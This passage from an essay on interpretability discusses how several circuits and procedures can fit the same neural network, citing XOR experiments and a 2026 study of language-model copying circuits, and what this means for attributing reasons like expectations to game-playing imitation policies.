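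A further difficulty is that several mechanisms may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to do this:

- Check that at least one input is true, and that they are not both true.
- Check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

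The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with everything else removed. On average, each could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways. They also tested two candidate procedures by searching the network for activity that behaved like each procedure's intermediate steps. For both procedures, they found activity that, when changed, always had the effect the procedure predicted.

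Here two procedures fit the same network, including its responses to interventions, and preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. Quine had a similar worry about two grammars that fit the same sentences.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's two hidden layers from two units each to five, the median number of explanations that began from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number fell as they trained a network to compute more functions at once, up to four. This modestly supports the cautious view's claim that harder tasks leave fewer possible mechanisms.

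These networks are far simpler than Maia or Leela, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger ones may behave differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues studied language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on a task that required copying a sequence. They found different circuits for common and rare words. Yet connections found only in one kind of word's circuits generally helped with the other kinds too, and a shared core accounted for nearly all of the performance in every model but the smallest. Finding different circuits is therefore not enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

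*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that varied with seven defensible choices in the analysis and were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers who find different circuits in two networks, or in one network at two ratings, need to test whether those circuits are functionally interchangeable before drawing a conclusion about mechanism.

This uncertainty affects some claims about reasons more than others. Both ways of computing "exclusive or" depend on both inputs, as anyone can confirm by changing the inputs. They differ only in their intermediate steps. The expectation that an opponent will choose Right is also an intermediate step. A researcher who found what looked like that expectation inside an imitation policy would still have to check whether an account without it fits the network equally well.
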